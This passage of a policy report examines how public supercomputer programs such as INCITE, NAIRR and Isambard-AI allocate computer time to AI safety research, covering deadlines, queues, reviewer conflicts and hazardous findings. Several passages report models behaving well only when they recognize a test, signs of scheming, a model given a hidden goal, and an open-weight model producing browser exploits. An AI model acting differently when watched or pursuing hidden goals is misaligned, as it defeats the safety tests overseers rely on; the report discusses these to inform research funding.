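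A lottery could help an unusual safety proposal that reviewers rated good but not outstanding, but not one they placed in the bottom tier because its subject did not match the priorities.

### How large is 1.4 million GPU-hours?

The largest award that a team could request in the 2026 call was 1.4 million GPU-hours. Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia superchips, each with one GPU, so the calculation is simple:

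1,400,000 GPU-hours ÷ 5,448 GPUs = 257 hours, or 10.7 days

One maximum award would therefore occupy all of Isambard-AI for nearly 11 days. In practice, a team would spread the work out, averaging about 160 GPUs over a year or 320 over six months. The call's whole allocation of 8 million GPU-hours would occupy the machine for about 61 days, or 17 percent of a year.

The 1.4 million figure is a limit on requests, and a list of winners and their awards was not easy to find in early December. UKRI and the government can also pause projects to make room for urgent national needs, so even successful teams are not guaranteed their hours.

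Isambard-AI's GPUs are also much faster than Summit's. CSET estimates that 3.77 exaFLOPS equals about 5,000 H100s, which implies around 750 trillion calculations per second for each H100, more than six times its figure for one of Summit's V100s. If Isambard-AI's GPUs perform like those H100s, 1.4 million hours on them would provide about 1.5 times as much computing as Rish's 5.9 million hours on Summit.

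### What each design delivered

The next table puts the cases on a common scale, using the chips' theoretical speed. The NAIRR pilot's total combines GPU-hours and node-hours, so its hours are not directly comparable with the others.

| Case | Computer time | Calculations at full speed | Part for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rish's INCITE award | 5.9 million GPU-hours | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | No public figure |
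| NAIRR pilot to mid-2024 | 3.3 million hours | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | No public figure |
| Largest possible award in the UK's 2026 open call | 1.4 million GPU-hours | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | None reserved |
| UK AI Security Institute | No public figure | Unknown | All, in principle |

Rish's award has the clearest public record because the team described its models and papers in one place. That record shows useful open AI research but very little safety research. The NAIRR pilot reached far more teams and supported some safety projects, but it was too broad to estimate how many from the published examples. The UK's reservation is the most closely tied to safety, but it has the least public information about how much computer time it provides.

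Some secrecy at the AI Security Institute is reasonable. If it published every test, companies could train their models to pass them, and criminals could learn which attacks work. But without revealing any test, it could report its total GPU-hours, the share it gives to outside groups and the number of projects. Outsiders could use those figures to check whether the government was keeping its promise.

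None of the programs appears to have tracked its rejected applicants, so even complete records of hours would not show how much safety research the time made possible. Geodesic's statement is the only direct claim that the time made research possible, and it concerns one paper. Even an excellent evaluation or interpretability study may have no effect on the systems people use, and there is no public assessment of whether developers changed their models because of research from any of these programs.

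NSF could answer the simplest of these questions with little extra work. The NAIRR pilot asked every team in the first call for short updates after one and three months and a three-page final report. NSF could use those reports to count the safety projects and add up their hours, then ask the teams whether anyone had used the results.

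## Do yearly calls, batch queues and scaling tests suit safety experiments?

Governments developed their allocation rules mainly for large simulations, which a team can plan a year ahead and run on thousands of nodes. Some safety experiments resemble these simulations, but many are small, and researchers choose each one after seeing the result of the last.

### A calendar for one study

A team that wanted INCITE time to study Claude Fable 5, a frontier model that Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, would have had six days to apply before the 2027 call closed. In *2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar*, Berrill, Bykov and Ghadar (2026) advised applicants to request time for test runs at least two months before the deadline, and said the awards would start on February 1, 2027.

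| Date | INCITE | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| April 15, 2026 | Latest advisable date to request time for test runs | |
| June 9 | | Releases Claude Fable 5 |
| June 15 | Stops accepting proposals | |
| Early November | Aims to tell applicants the results | |
| November 9 | | Releases Claude Fable 5.2 |
| February 1, 2027 | Starts the new awards | |

The team should have requested its test time almost two months before Fable 5 came out. If it still submitted a proposal in six days, it could start work 237 days after the release, when Fable 5.2 would be 84 days old. If it missed the deadline and INCITE keeps similar dates next year, the team would start in early 2028, about 20 months after the release.

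The team could not run Fable 5 on Frontier because Anthropic does not release the model's parameters. It would have to query the model through Anthropic's service and use the supercomputer for related work, such as generating attacks with an open-weight model. Open-weight models are easier to study on this timetable because a team can keep a copy and run it whenever its allocation begins.

The delay does the most harm to questions about a particular model, such as whether it helps with cyberattacks, whether its safeguards withstand a known trick, or whether it behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Developers and governments need those answers while people are using the model.

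Questions about methods go out of date more slowly. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested whether removing dangerous biology from a model's training data can keep the model ignorant of it. The study used the architecture of Pythia, a family of open models from 2023, and a newer design would not have changed the question. An eight-month wait would have delayed the result but probably not reduced its value. Interpretability methods fall somewhere in between, because one that works on a small, old model may fail on a larger one.

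INCITE also does not accept proposals without a table of dated milestones and the node-hours for each. The rules don't forbid a safety team from switching to a newer model halfway through, but the team would have to explain the change at renewal.

Other programs are much faster. ACCESS decides on requests in its three smaller tiers within about two weeks, so fixed application dates are mainly a problem for teams that need a very large award.

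### How much computing do published experiments use?

Interpretability studies can be very small by a supercomputer's standards. Many of them train sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal signals into simpler features that people may be able to understand. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) reports about 20 GPU-days (480 GPU-hours) on H100s. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) used an estimated 500 hours on A100s, plus 100 for preliminary experiments. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), which compares two ways of making a model's inner workings easier to read, used 1,000 to 1,200 hours on the newer H200, not counting exploratory runs.

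*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) evaluates the tests researchers use to compare sparse autoencoders. Its main experiments add up to roughly 700 to 850 H100-hours. The paper estimates that the whole project used two to three times as much compute, which would be about 1,400 to 2,600 H100-hours.

Training models from scratch takes far more computer time. O'Brien and colleagues used a list of keywords, and in some versions also an AI model, to find and remove documents related to biological threats. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. One complete training run took about 15,632 GPU-hours, or five days on 128 H100s. The models trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on biological threats, although they could still use dangerous information in a prompt.

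The models that the team released imply four long training runs of 500 billion tokens and eight shorter final phases of 50 billion. At the same rate, the total would be:

(4 × 500 billion + 8 × 50 billion) ÷ 550 billion × 15,632 = about 68,000 GPU-hours

On Frontier, INCITE's threshold for small requests is nearly 1.2 million GPU-hours. The table compares the studies with that threshold and the ACCESS tiers, using the illustrative rate of 100 credits per GPU-hour.

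| Study | GPU-hours | Share of INCITE's threshold | Smallest ACCESS tier that would cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* | 480 | 0.04% | Explore |
| *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* | 600 | 0.05% | Explore |
| *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* | 1,000–1,200 | 0.1% | Explore |
| *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* | 1,400–2,600 | 0.1–0.2% | Explore |
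| O'Brien and colleagues, one training run | 15,632 | 1.3% | Accelerate |
| O'Brien and colleagues, all training runs | about 68,000 | 6% | Maximize |

The percentages don't adjust for GPU speed, and an H100 is considerably faster at AI work than one of Frontier's GPUs. Even if each H100-hour became ten GPU-hours on Frontier, the whole filtering study would need 680,000 GPU-hours, which is 58 percent of the threshold and 12 percent of the median Frontier award for 2026. Berrill and colleagues give that median as 700,000 node-hours.

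These few studies can't represent the whole field. The benchmark study evaluates research tools, so it is a poor guide to how much computing it takes to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities. Published figures also depend on how much computing researchers could get. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing. On four H100s, one of O'Brien and colleagues' training runs would take more than five months. Researchers with so little computing will mostly publish small experiments, even if they would run larger ones given more.

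### What a scaling test rewards

INCITE applicants must usually show that their main runs can make effective use of at least 20 percent of the system. On Frontier, that means about 1,970 nodes, or nearly 15,800 GPUs.

O'Brien and colleagues' experiment shows why a useful training run may not grow that large. Their models read about 4.2 million tokens between updates, in sequences of 2,048 tokens:

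4,194,304 tokens ÷ 2,048 tokens per sequence = 2,048 sequences

The simplest way to share the work is to give each GPU its own sequences, but any GPUs beyond 2,048 would then be idle. Those 2,048 GPUs fill only 256 Frontier nodes, or 2.6 percent of the machine. To use a fifth of it, the team would have to divide each sequence or the model among about eight GPUs, which would then spend more of their time exchanging data. The team could instead train the model on more text between updates, but that changes how the model learns. Either way, the team would learn nothing more about whether filtering works.

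INCITE accepts large sets of separate runs if the team shows that the work would take unacceptably long on a smaller machine and has software to manage the runs. Training about 123 models at once, each on 128 GPUs, would fill a fifth of Frontier. A project comparing a hundred ways of filtering data could therefore make a serious case for time.

Small evaluations are less likely to qualify, even in large numbers. The benchmark study ran 1,464 evaluations, six on each of 244 saved versions of its autoencoders. They could easily run side by side, but together they took only 500 to 650 GPU-hours. INCITE does not accept small jobs bundled together only to reach the required size.

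Many experiments can't run side by side at all, because each result determines the next step. Consider a researcher tracing why a model gives a harmful answer. Each experiment has two possible results, and each result suggests a different follow-up. If the researcher waits for each result, ten experiments are enough. To run everything at once, the researcher would have to prepare for every possible sequence of results:

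1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 experiments

The larger plan is easier to put in a milestone table and would score better on a scaling test, but 1,013 of its experiments would be unnecessary. An applicant who chose the smaller plan could list its starting point and total hours but not its later runs.

INCITE allows for some of these differences. It considers the short history of large AI projects when it assesses readiness, and it may send a proposal to a separate data and AI panel. It also exempts some computer science from the minimum request if the work needs a large part of the machine for a short time. The scaling rule is reasonable because Frontier can run calculations that few other machines can. A small safety experiment should run on a cheaper machine if the researchers have access to one.

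### Waiting in the queue

Supercomputer users complained about slow test cycles long before safety researchers joined them. *Considering Time in Designing Large-Scale Systems for Scientific Computing* (Chen, Poon and colleagues, 2016) draws on 26 interviews with 15 scientists, engineers and staff who worked with NERSC's machines. One scientist missed being able to "test something, change it" as on a workstation, because even short debugging jobs had to wait in the queue. Another reported that a job at number 1,300 in the queue had started within an hour, while one that had reached number 100 later dropped back to 1,500.

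Waiting gave a scientist time to prepare the next run, and Chen and colleagues suggested that it might also leave room for reflection. They spoke to only a few scientists, who mostly ran simulations, and the machines have changed since. But the complaint about waiting applies at least as strongly to interpretability, where a researcher may want to try twenty small changes in an afternoon.

Frontier's time limits make small experiments harder to run. A job on 1 to 91 nodes can run for at most two hours, while a job on 184 or more can run for twelve. The training runs in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* took 3 to 15 hours on a single node, so at the same speed on Frontier, the longest would have to be split into eight jobs. One of O'Brien and colleagues' models could be trained on 16 Frontier nodes, but that would take 62 jobs.

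OLCF has a separate queue for jobs of up to 64 nodes and 24 hours, which would reduce those 62 jobs to six, but each user can run only one job in it at a time. Teams that train models already save their progress regularly, and OLCF considers requests for longer runs, so the limits are mostly an inconvenience.

Charging by the node-hour puts the smallest experiments at a disadvantage. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* ran every experiment on one GPU at a time. On Frontier, where each node can be used as eight GPUs, the team would be charged for eight times the GPU time it used unless it rewrote its scripts to run eight experiments together.

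Argonne also gives larger jobs higher priority. According to ALCF's *Queue and Scheduling Policy*, very large jobs submitted to Aurora by Sunday evening normally get a priority boost on Big Run Day at the start of the week. Aurora also accepts small jobs. ALCF's *Minimum Node Size Extended for Aurora Tiny Queues* announced that the machine's smallest production queue would accept jobs of 1 to 512 nodes through September 2025.

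### Interactive work and models on demand

Batch queues suit programs that can run unsupervised. British operators told Zachariadis and colleagues that batch processing works poorly for developing code and for cybersecurity research. Both have close equivalents in AI safety, such as writing new interpretability tools and attacking a model to find its weaknesses.

Researchers can request an interactive session on Frontier and type commands directly on the nodes, but they may have to wait for it to start. The session also occupies its nodes while the researcher thinks. If someone keeps one node open for an eight-hour day and its GPUs work for a tenth of that time, the project is charged for 64 GPU-hours and uses 6.4. Operators often divide their hardware in advance between batch and interactive work, and Zachariadis and colleagues describe adjusting that split to demand as an unsolved problem.

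AI agents carry out long tasks in many small steps, so testing them requires a model that stays loaded and can respond at each step. In a batch queue, the model is available only while its job is running. If the job reaches a two-hour limit mid-task, the researchers have to restore both the model and the agent's work or start again.

National centers have begun to offer access to AI models on demand. *FIRST* (2025) presents a toolkit for this, developed with Argonne's computers. A shared service also wastes less computing capacity, because one loaded model can serve many users. Such a service would suit evaluations that need only a model's answers. Interpretability researchers would also need it to return the model's internal signals, and anyone testing a modified model would need permission to load it.

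INCITE's 2027 application has a new question about whether a project needs real-time or on-demand services. Berrill and colleagues present it as a way to identify projects with unusual needs, but do not promise that the centers can meet those needs.

Another rule could stop some evaluations altogether. The centers that run Frontier and Aurora prohibit storing information on them about developing nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. O'Brien and colleagues avoided the most dangerous material by testing for harmless knowledge related to biological threats, taken from a public benchmark. A team testing whether a model gives usable instructions for a weapon might produce information that the centers prohibit.

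### AMD and Intel processors

AI researchers mostly use Nvidia's chips, as all the studies in the table did. Frontier has AMD GPUs and Aurora has Intel ones. Most researchers write their models in PyTorch, a software library with versions for all three makers, so ordinary code may need few changes. The rest of the move takes more work:

1. The team installs versions of its other software that support the new chip, or finds replacements.
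2. It translates any code written in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, usually into HIP for AMD or SYCL for Intel. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* used modified kernels, small programs that run directly on the GPU, and these are the parts most likely to need translation.
3. It checks that the experiment fits in memory. Each Frontier GPU has 64 gigabytes, compared with 80 on the H100s in the benchmark study.
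4. It repeats a known experiment, because small differences in arithmetic between chips could otherwise look like a scientific result.
5. It measures the code's speed for the proposal.

INCITE prefers performance measurements from the machine the applicant wants to use. Applicants for Frontier can instead combine tests on another large GPU system with a few on an AMD chip, or project performance from the chips' specifications. For Aurora, INCITE also accepts performance data from Nvidia's A100. A team that has never used these chips can therefore apply, but reviewers may trust its estimates less.

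Adapting code to a supercomputer makes little sense for the smallest studies. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, 480 H100-hours would cost $1,440 to rent, which is probably less than a programmer costs for a week. For a project that needs a million GPU-hours, a month of adaptation is a minor expense.

Chen and colleagues also reported a problem with Python. Some users who started Python programs on thousands of nodes waited at least an hour while every node loaded the same files, and the center charged them for the wait. One scientist found a workaround with help from engineers, and the center was looking for a permanent solution. Most AI software uses Python, so a safety team moving from 8 GPUs to 8,000 should test how long its program takes to start.

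### Large training runs and small awards

Safety experiments that train many models are a much better match for these machines. Argonne's team has shown that Intel chips can handle work of this kind. ALCF's *LLMs on Aurora* (2025) reports that it trained AuroraGPT-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens. Training takes computing roughly in proportion to the number of parameters times the number of tokens:

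- AuroraGPT-7B: 7 billion × 2 trillion = 1.4 × 10²²
- O'Brien and colleagues' models together: 6.9 billion × 2.4 trillion = about 1.7 × 10²²

The whole filtering study therefore took about a fifth more compute than one model that Argonne had already trained. The comparison ignores failed runs and differences in efficiency, but it suggests that a similar safety study could run on Aurora.

An INCITE award would allow a much more ambitious version. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment (INCITE) Program* reports that Silvia Crivelli's group received 200,000 node-hours on Frontier to develop language models for public health. That is 1.6 million GPU-hours, enough to cover O'Brien and colleagues' training runs more than twice, even if it took ten Frontier GPU-hours to match one H100-hour. A safety team could use such an award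 to repeat each run with different random starting points, or to test whether filtering still works in larger models. It could plan most of those runs in advance, and the results would still be valuable after a company released a new model.

O'Brien and colleagues instead trained their models under a commercial computing contract worth $476,000. They used Isambard to test whether they could restore the missing knowledge. Isambard-AI has Nvidia chips, so researchers who use it avoid most of the work of adapting their code.

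Discretionary time is a reasonable alternative for smaller experiments on Frontier and Aurora. Berrill and colleagues describe awards of up to thousands of node-hours. The largest of the four interpretability studies would need about 325 node-hours if it kept all eight GPUs busy, or 3,250 if the work ran ten times slower than on an H100. But a safety team would compete for this time with future INCITE applicants and the centers' own strategic programs.

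Britain's access routes leave a gap between small and large experiments. Any of the four interpretability studies would fit the Gateway route. A single training run the size of O'Brien and colleagues' 15,632 GPU-hour run is too big for Gateway and too small for the 2026 open access call. It would fit Rapid Access, but that route is only for companies.

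## Can reviewers judge safety work, and is computer time what it lacks?

An allocation program with better deadlines and shorter queues would still have to decide which safety proposals deserve the time. Reviewers in established fields have shared tests for judging proposals. INCITE (2026) asks its reviewers whether a team has justified its request in terms of "resolution, convergence, etc." A supernova simulation, for example, divides a star into cells. If smaller cells would change the answer, the original cells were too large. A physicist can apply that test regardless of how important they think supernovae are.

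Safety researchers also share some technical standards, such as careful controls and repeatable results. But they disagree about whether a technically sound result would make AI systems safer.

### Two views of interpretability

In December 2025, researchers at two leading AI companies published opposing views of what interpretability research should do. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's interpretability team had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. The team now prefers to work on "proxy tasks," measurable problems in current models that stand in for problems it expects in future ones.

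Its main example is Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behavior had fallen to zero because the model had become much better at recognizing tests and behaved well during them. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern in the model's internal signals that was associated with recognizing a test. When they subtracted it, misaligned behavior appeared about 8 percent of the time. Their partial understanding of the model was enough to repair the test.

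In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, OpenAI researcher Leo Gao personally defends the older goal of fully understanding neural networks, starting with small ones. A model's behavior may not reveal whether it is secretly pursuing its own aims, and a safety method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. Gao points to rapid progress. A 2022 explanation of one simple behavior involved more than 1,500 channels, while newer work explains behaviors of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. The comparison is imperfect because the newer work used models built to be easy to interpret.

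The two sides also measure success differently. DeepMind's team would judge ambitious work by its results on practical tasks. Gao would test whether an explanation accounts for what the model does, and concedes that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest such tests. DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and now thinks it learned too little because it tracked the wrong measurements. A reviewer who agreed with the team could mark down a well-designed autoencoder study that another reviewer would rate highly.

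DeepMind's team still calls full reverse-engineering "one bet among several," so the dispute is mostly about where the next researcher or GPU-hour should go, which is the question an allocation panel has to answer. Other researchers disagree more deeply. In the discussion below *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one argued that whole parts of the field were not attempting work that could solve misalignment. Another replied that most progress comes from modest improvements, which could reduce the risk substantially.

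### What the disagreement does to a ranking

INCITE assigns each proposal one primary and two secondary reviewers. Suppose half of all reviewers favor the pragmatic approach and half favor the ambitious one, and they score three proposals from 1 to 6. The scores below are invented and deliberately extreme.

| Proposal | Pragmatic reviewer | Ambitious reviewer | Average, two pragmatic and one ambitious | Average, one pragmatic and two ambitious | Average, two of each |
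|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a large model from recognizing tests | 6 | 1 | 4.3 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Explain a small model completely | 1 | 6 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| Improve an existing benchmark | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

With three reviewers, the winner depends on which side happens to have the majority. With two reviewers from each side, the benchmark wins, although nobody ranked it first.

Adding reviewers helps when they disagree by chance, as many grant reviewers seem to. It helps less with safety work, because a larger panel mainly gives a more precise estimate of how popular each view is. The more popular view may be right, but the average score isn't evidence of that.

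A scoring formula can also take sides. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked 53 experts to rate areas from a list of 105. (This is a different O'Brien from the one who led the data-filtering study.) The experts rated importance by whether solving an area's problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing over $10 billion in damage. They rated tractability by whether $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The researchers then multiplied the average ratings:

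promise = importance × tractability

Monitoring AI agents scored 19.7 out of 25 when its ratings for importance and tractability were multiplied (4.67 × 4.22). Some work on understanding models deeply rated highly for importance but not for tractability, and the researchers acknowledge that a two-year limit puts slower work at a disadvantage. A panel that adopted this formula would favor pragmatic work without debating whether it should.

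The survey also found some agreement. All but one of the 53 experts named at least one area as both important and tractable, and six of the ten most promising areas involved better tests for dangerous abilities. A panel might therefore agree fairly easily on evaluation work. But only three or four experts rated the top area, so its exact rank means little.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, found that they disagreed more about misalignment and dangerous capabilities than about some other risks. It suggests that these risks are hard to estimate because there is no historical record of how often such harms occur. An allocation panel would need to judge which countermeasures would work, and the study did not ask the experts about that.

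### Would conflict rules leave enough reviewers?

AI companies employ many of the people best qualified to review safety work. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five companies and six American universities. The companies produced 383 of them, about a third. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for this work than any of the universities. INCITE has historically drawn 5 to 10 percent of its peer reviewers from industry, so a safety panel with the same mix would leave out much of the field's expertise.

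University researchers often have ties to companies too. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites a 2020 study finding that a large majority of computer science faculty had at some point worked for a big technology company or received money from one. Independent safety groups rely heavily on philanthropy, and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has long been the largest donor, so an applicant and a reviewer could easily depend on the same funder.

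Supercomputer programs mostly define conflicts as ties between a reviewer and an applicant. INCITE's reviewers can read every proposal in their panel's field, but they must declare their conflicts, leave the discussion of those proposals and give them no rating. The rules in NSF NCAR's *CHAP*, for a panel that allocates time at the National Center for Atmospheric Research, are more specific. They cover:

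- employment in the applicant's department
- joint research and publication within the past four years
- a thesis supervised within the past ten years
- family ties, business partnerships and close friendships

The Department of Energy's *Call for Reviewers* for the Genesis Mission excludes anyone who applied as a project leader or senior team member. Distributed review instead requires every applicant to review.

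A rough calculation shows how far the Genesis rule would shrink a safety panel. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues invited 515 researchers to take their survey, and 53 did. Suppose a safety program receives 40 proposals, each with four senior researchers from those 515, and nobody is on two teams.

1. The rule excludes 40 × 4 = 160 people and leaves 355.
2. If the same share of them agree to help, the program gets about 37 reviewers.
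3. At three reviews per proposal, they must write 120 reviews, or just over three each.

That is a light load compared with ALMA's 14 per reviewer. Reviewers would be scarce in narrow specialties. The survey's 546 ratings average about five per research area, so excluding applicants and their recent co-authors could leave nobody in some areas. The program could bring in machine-learning or security researchers from outside the field, who could judge the methods but would know less about the risks.

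The existing rules also miss some of the conflicts that matter most in AI safety. An Anthropic employee reviewing a university team's proposal to test Claude for dangerous behavior might have no personal connection to the team, but the result could embarrass Anthropic. NCAR's policy has a general clause about anything that would prevent an objective review, and the panel's chair decides whether it applies. None of these rules specifically mentions a shared donor or a rival theory of safety.

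Disclosing a conflict of interest is a milder alternative to excluding the reviewer. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that tests and audits AI systems. Several of the paper's recommendations could expand Irregular's market, and Irregular's staff helped design the research. Readers can discount the paper's advice, but a reviewer's score still counts toward the average after the conflict is disclosed.

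Recusal does not help when most reviewers share the same assumptions. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) argues that prominent researchers at elite universities and major laboratories often favor technical, quantitative methods over studies of people. A panel could follow every conflict-of-interest rule and still undervalue research on how people use and trust AI systems.

### Research that serves both safety and capability

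A researcher who learns how a model works also learns something about how to build a better one. Interpretability researchers discovered induction heads, parts of a language model that continue a pattern by copying what followed it earlier in the text. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits that discovery with improving state space models, a competing design for language models. The paper presents this as a success for interpretability, but someone worried about the pace of AI progress might see it as a drawback.

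A panel that scores scientific impact has reasons to favor capability research over safety research. INCITE asks reviewers whether a project can make high-impact advances in its field, how original it is and how well qualified its team is. For proposals from industry, reviewers may also count economic or strategic benefits to the business. INCITE doesn't ask them whether the results would reduce a risk or could create one. They could give credit for safety under "broader impact," but nothing requires them to.

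Capability gains are also easier to see than safety gains. Other researchers can use a faster model within weeks and cite it, while the benefit of a safety project may be an accident that never happens. The 2023 INCITE award, for example, led to popular general-purpose models but little alignment work.

Judging teams by reputation may add to the bias. INCITE reserves its top rating for teams with "the top experts in this field." *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that papers with Big Tech funding are more insular and have more citation impact, so reviewers who used citations to identify top experts would tend to favor researchers with company funding.

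The usual reply is that useful safety work often needs capable models. Researchers could not have studied the problem that Anthropic found in Sonnet 4.5 using a model that couldn't recognize a test. DeepMind's team notes more generally that recent models show signs of scheming and other worrying behavior that earlier ones did not. A team that trains a strong open-weight model may therefore make later safety research possible.

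This is a good argument for studying capable models but a weaker one for making new ones, because researchers can often use an existing model or deliberately train a worrying behavior into it. DeepMind's team describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden goal and other researchers tried to discover it. Reviewers could reasonably ask a team that wants to train a new model what it would learn that it couldn't learn from existing ones.

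### Findings that researchers should not publish

Most allocation programs expect teams to publish, but some safety findings are dangerous to release in full. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an example from October 2026. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, took Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users and turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. The public benefits from knowing that this is possible, but not from having the attack code.

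The NAIRR Pilot required open results. The instructions for its safety-themed first call told teams that expected to produce commercial intellectual property to make arrangements with the computing centers, but offered no similar option for teams with hazardous findings. Such a team could still have published its methods and overall scores and withheld the details, but it would have had to agree with the program on whether that counted as open.

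INCITE's paid proprietary agreements suit a company protecting a product, but they would be odd for a university team keeping an attack secret for everyone's benefit. The team would also probably struggle to pay.

Proposals can leak information too. If a team described an attack in detail, everyone on its review panel could read it. All INCITE reviewers sign a nondisclosure agreement, which reduces the risk. Applicants can also leave proprietary details out of the proposal and send them to INCITE's manager under a separate agreement, which they must request at least a month before the deadline.

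Security on the machines sets another limit. INCITE's centers meet the "moderate" standard, the middle of three levels on a US government scale. It suits information whose exposure could do serious harm, while "high" is for severe or catastrophic harm. INCITE judges sensitivity by the whole project, including its purpose, code, inputs and outputs. A team testing an AI model's safeguards would therefore have to consider the prompts that defeat them and the resulting answers, as well as the final paper.

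This level of security is enough for most interpretability research, experiments on training data and tests with harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge. The centers can agree on extra protection for some sensitive work, such as export-controlled software, but they prohibit information about developing weapons of mass destruction. AI companies would also have good reason not to put the parameters of their best models on a machine with thousands of outside users.

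### Work that computer time alone can't support

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues name three obstacles to safety research: too little funding, too few skilled researchers, and uncertainty about which directions would help most. These were the starting point of their survey, not findings from it. Computing is part of the funding problem, but an allocation of computer time can't train researchers or cover the extra costs of studying people, which *Studying People to Study AI* recommends that funders budget for.

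Some safety research also needs access that a computing center doesn't control.

| Research | What it needs besides staff | Could an allocation supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining small models trained from scratch | Computer time and public data | Yes |
| Looking inside an open-weight model | Computer time and the model's parameters | Yes |
| Testing a frontier model's answers | Permission to query the model | Only if the program includes credits |
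| Changing a frontier model's internal signals | The company's parameters | No |
| Tracing a frontier model's behavior to its training | The company's training records | No |
| Studying harm among a product's users | Usage logs and incident reports | No |

The two visions of interpretability fall in different rows. Gao's approach can begin with small models that a university could train. Anthropic's experiment on Sonnet 4.5 needed the model's parameters, so an outsider could not have repeated it with any amount of time on Frontier.

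Strauss and colleagues write that only the companies can see how users interact with their models, which safety incidents have occurred, what data they used to fine-tune the models and how the models performed in internal tests. Academics who partner with a company often need its approval to publish. Strauss and colleagues recommend giving outsiders structured access to this information, probably with legal protection for companies that provide it.

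They also found that only 4 percent of the companies' papers and 6 percent of the universities' covered high-stakes topics in deployed systems, such as persuasion, misinformation and medical use. Missing data could explain the universities' low figure. But the companies had the data and devoted a smaller share of their papers to these topics, so access to data alone wouldn't guarantee the research.

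Existing access programs mostly let researchers query a model. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program and Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program have offered free credits, and the UK's AI Security Institute offers similar credits to its grantees. Credits are very useful for evaluations, but they don't give researchers access to the model's parameters or training records. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues recommend more subsidized access to frontier models and cite the NAIRR pilot as an example of how to provide it.

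### How far do open-weight models trail?

Outsiders can do more of this work themselves if open-weight models are nearly as capable as closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap on December 3, 2026, by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a combined index of benchmarks. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

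Other estimates of the lag are longer, including Epoch AI's finding of six to seven months in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* found a bigger gap on private benchmarks than on public ones. Developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen, so private benchmarks are probably the better guide.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Combined index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
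| Raschka, December 2026 | Combined index, Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, May 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, May 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

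Companies may also have stronger models that they haven't released, which none of these estimates would capture.

On Raschka's index, the wait for a comparable open-weight model is shorter than the wait for computer time through INCITE. A team that applied in June 2026 to study a model as capable as Claude Fable 5 could not start work until early 2027, but Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher than Fable 5, became available to download on November 4.

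Two models with similar scores can behave very differently. A researcher can study Kimi K3.1 Pro to learn how a highly capable model represents the fact that it is being tested, but can't learn from it whether Fable 5 does the same. Developers who release a model's parameters often keep its training data private, so researchers can't answer some questions about where a behavior came from.

For large open-weight models, computer time matters a great deal. Kimi puts K3.1 Pro in the class of models with 3 trillion parameters. If each parameter takes one byte, the model fills 3,000 gigabytes:

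3,000 gigabytes ÷ 64 gigabytes per GPU = 47 GPUs, or six Frontier nodes

That is nearly 12 times the four GPUs available to a typical academic AI researcher in the 2024 survey. Researchers would also need memory for the text the model processes and the internal signals they record, so ten nodes might be more realistic. Running them continuously for 30 days would take 7,200 node-hours, which is about 5 percent of INCITE's threshold for small requests on Frontier and within the range of a discretionary award.

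## How could a safety compute program borrow from these rules?

Most published designs for public AI computing are for AI research in general. The main American designs followed a January 2021 law that created a task force to plan NAIRR, and they took many of their allocation rules from supercomputer programs such as XSEDE. A safety program could reuse those rules, but it would have to accommodate experiments too big for a trial award and too small for a full panel review.

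### Designs for a national AI resource

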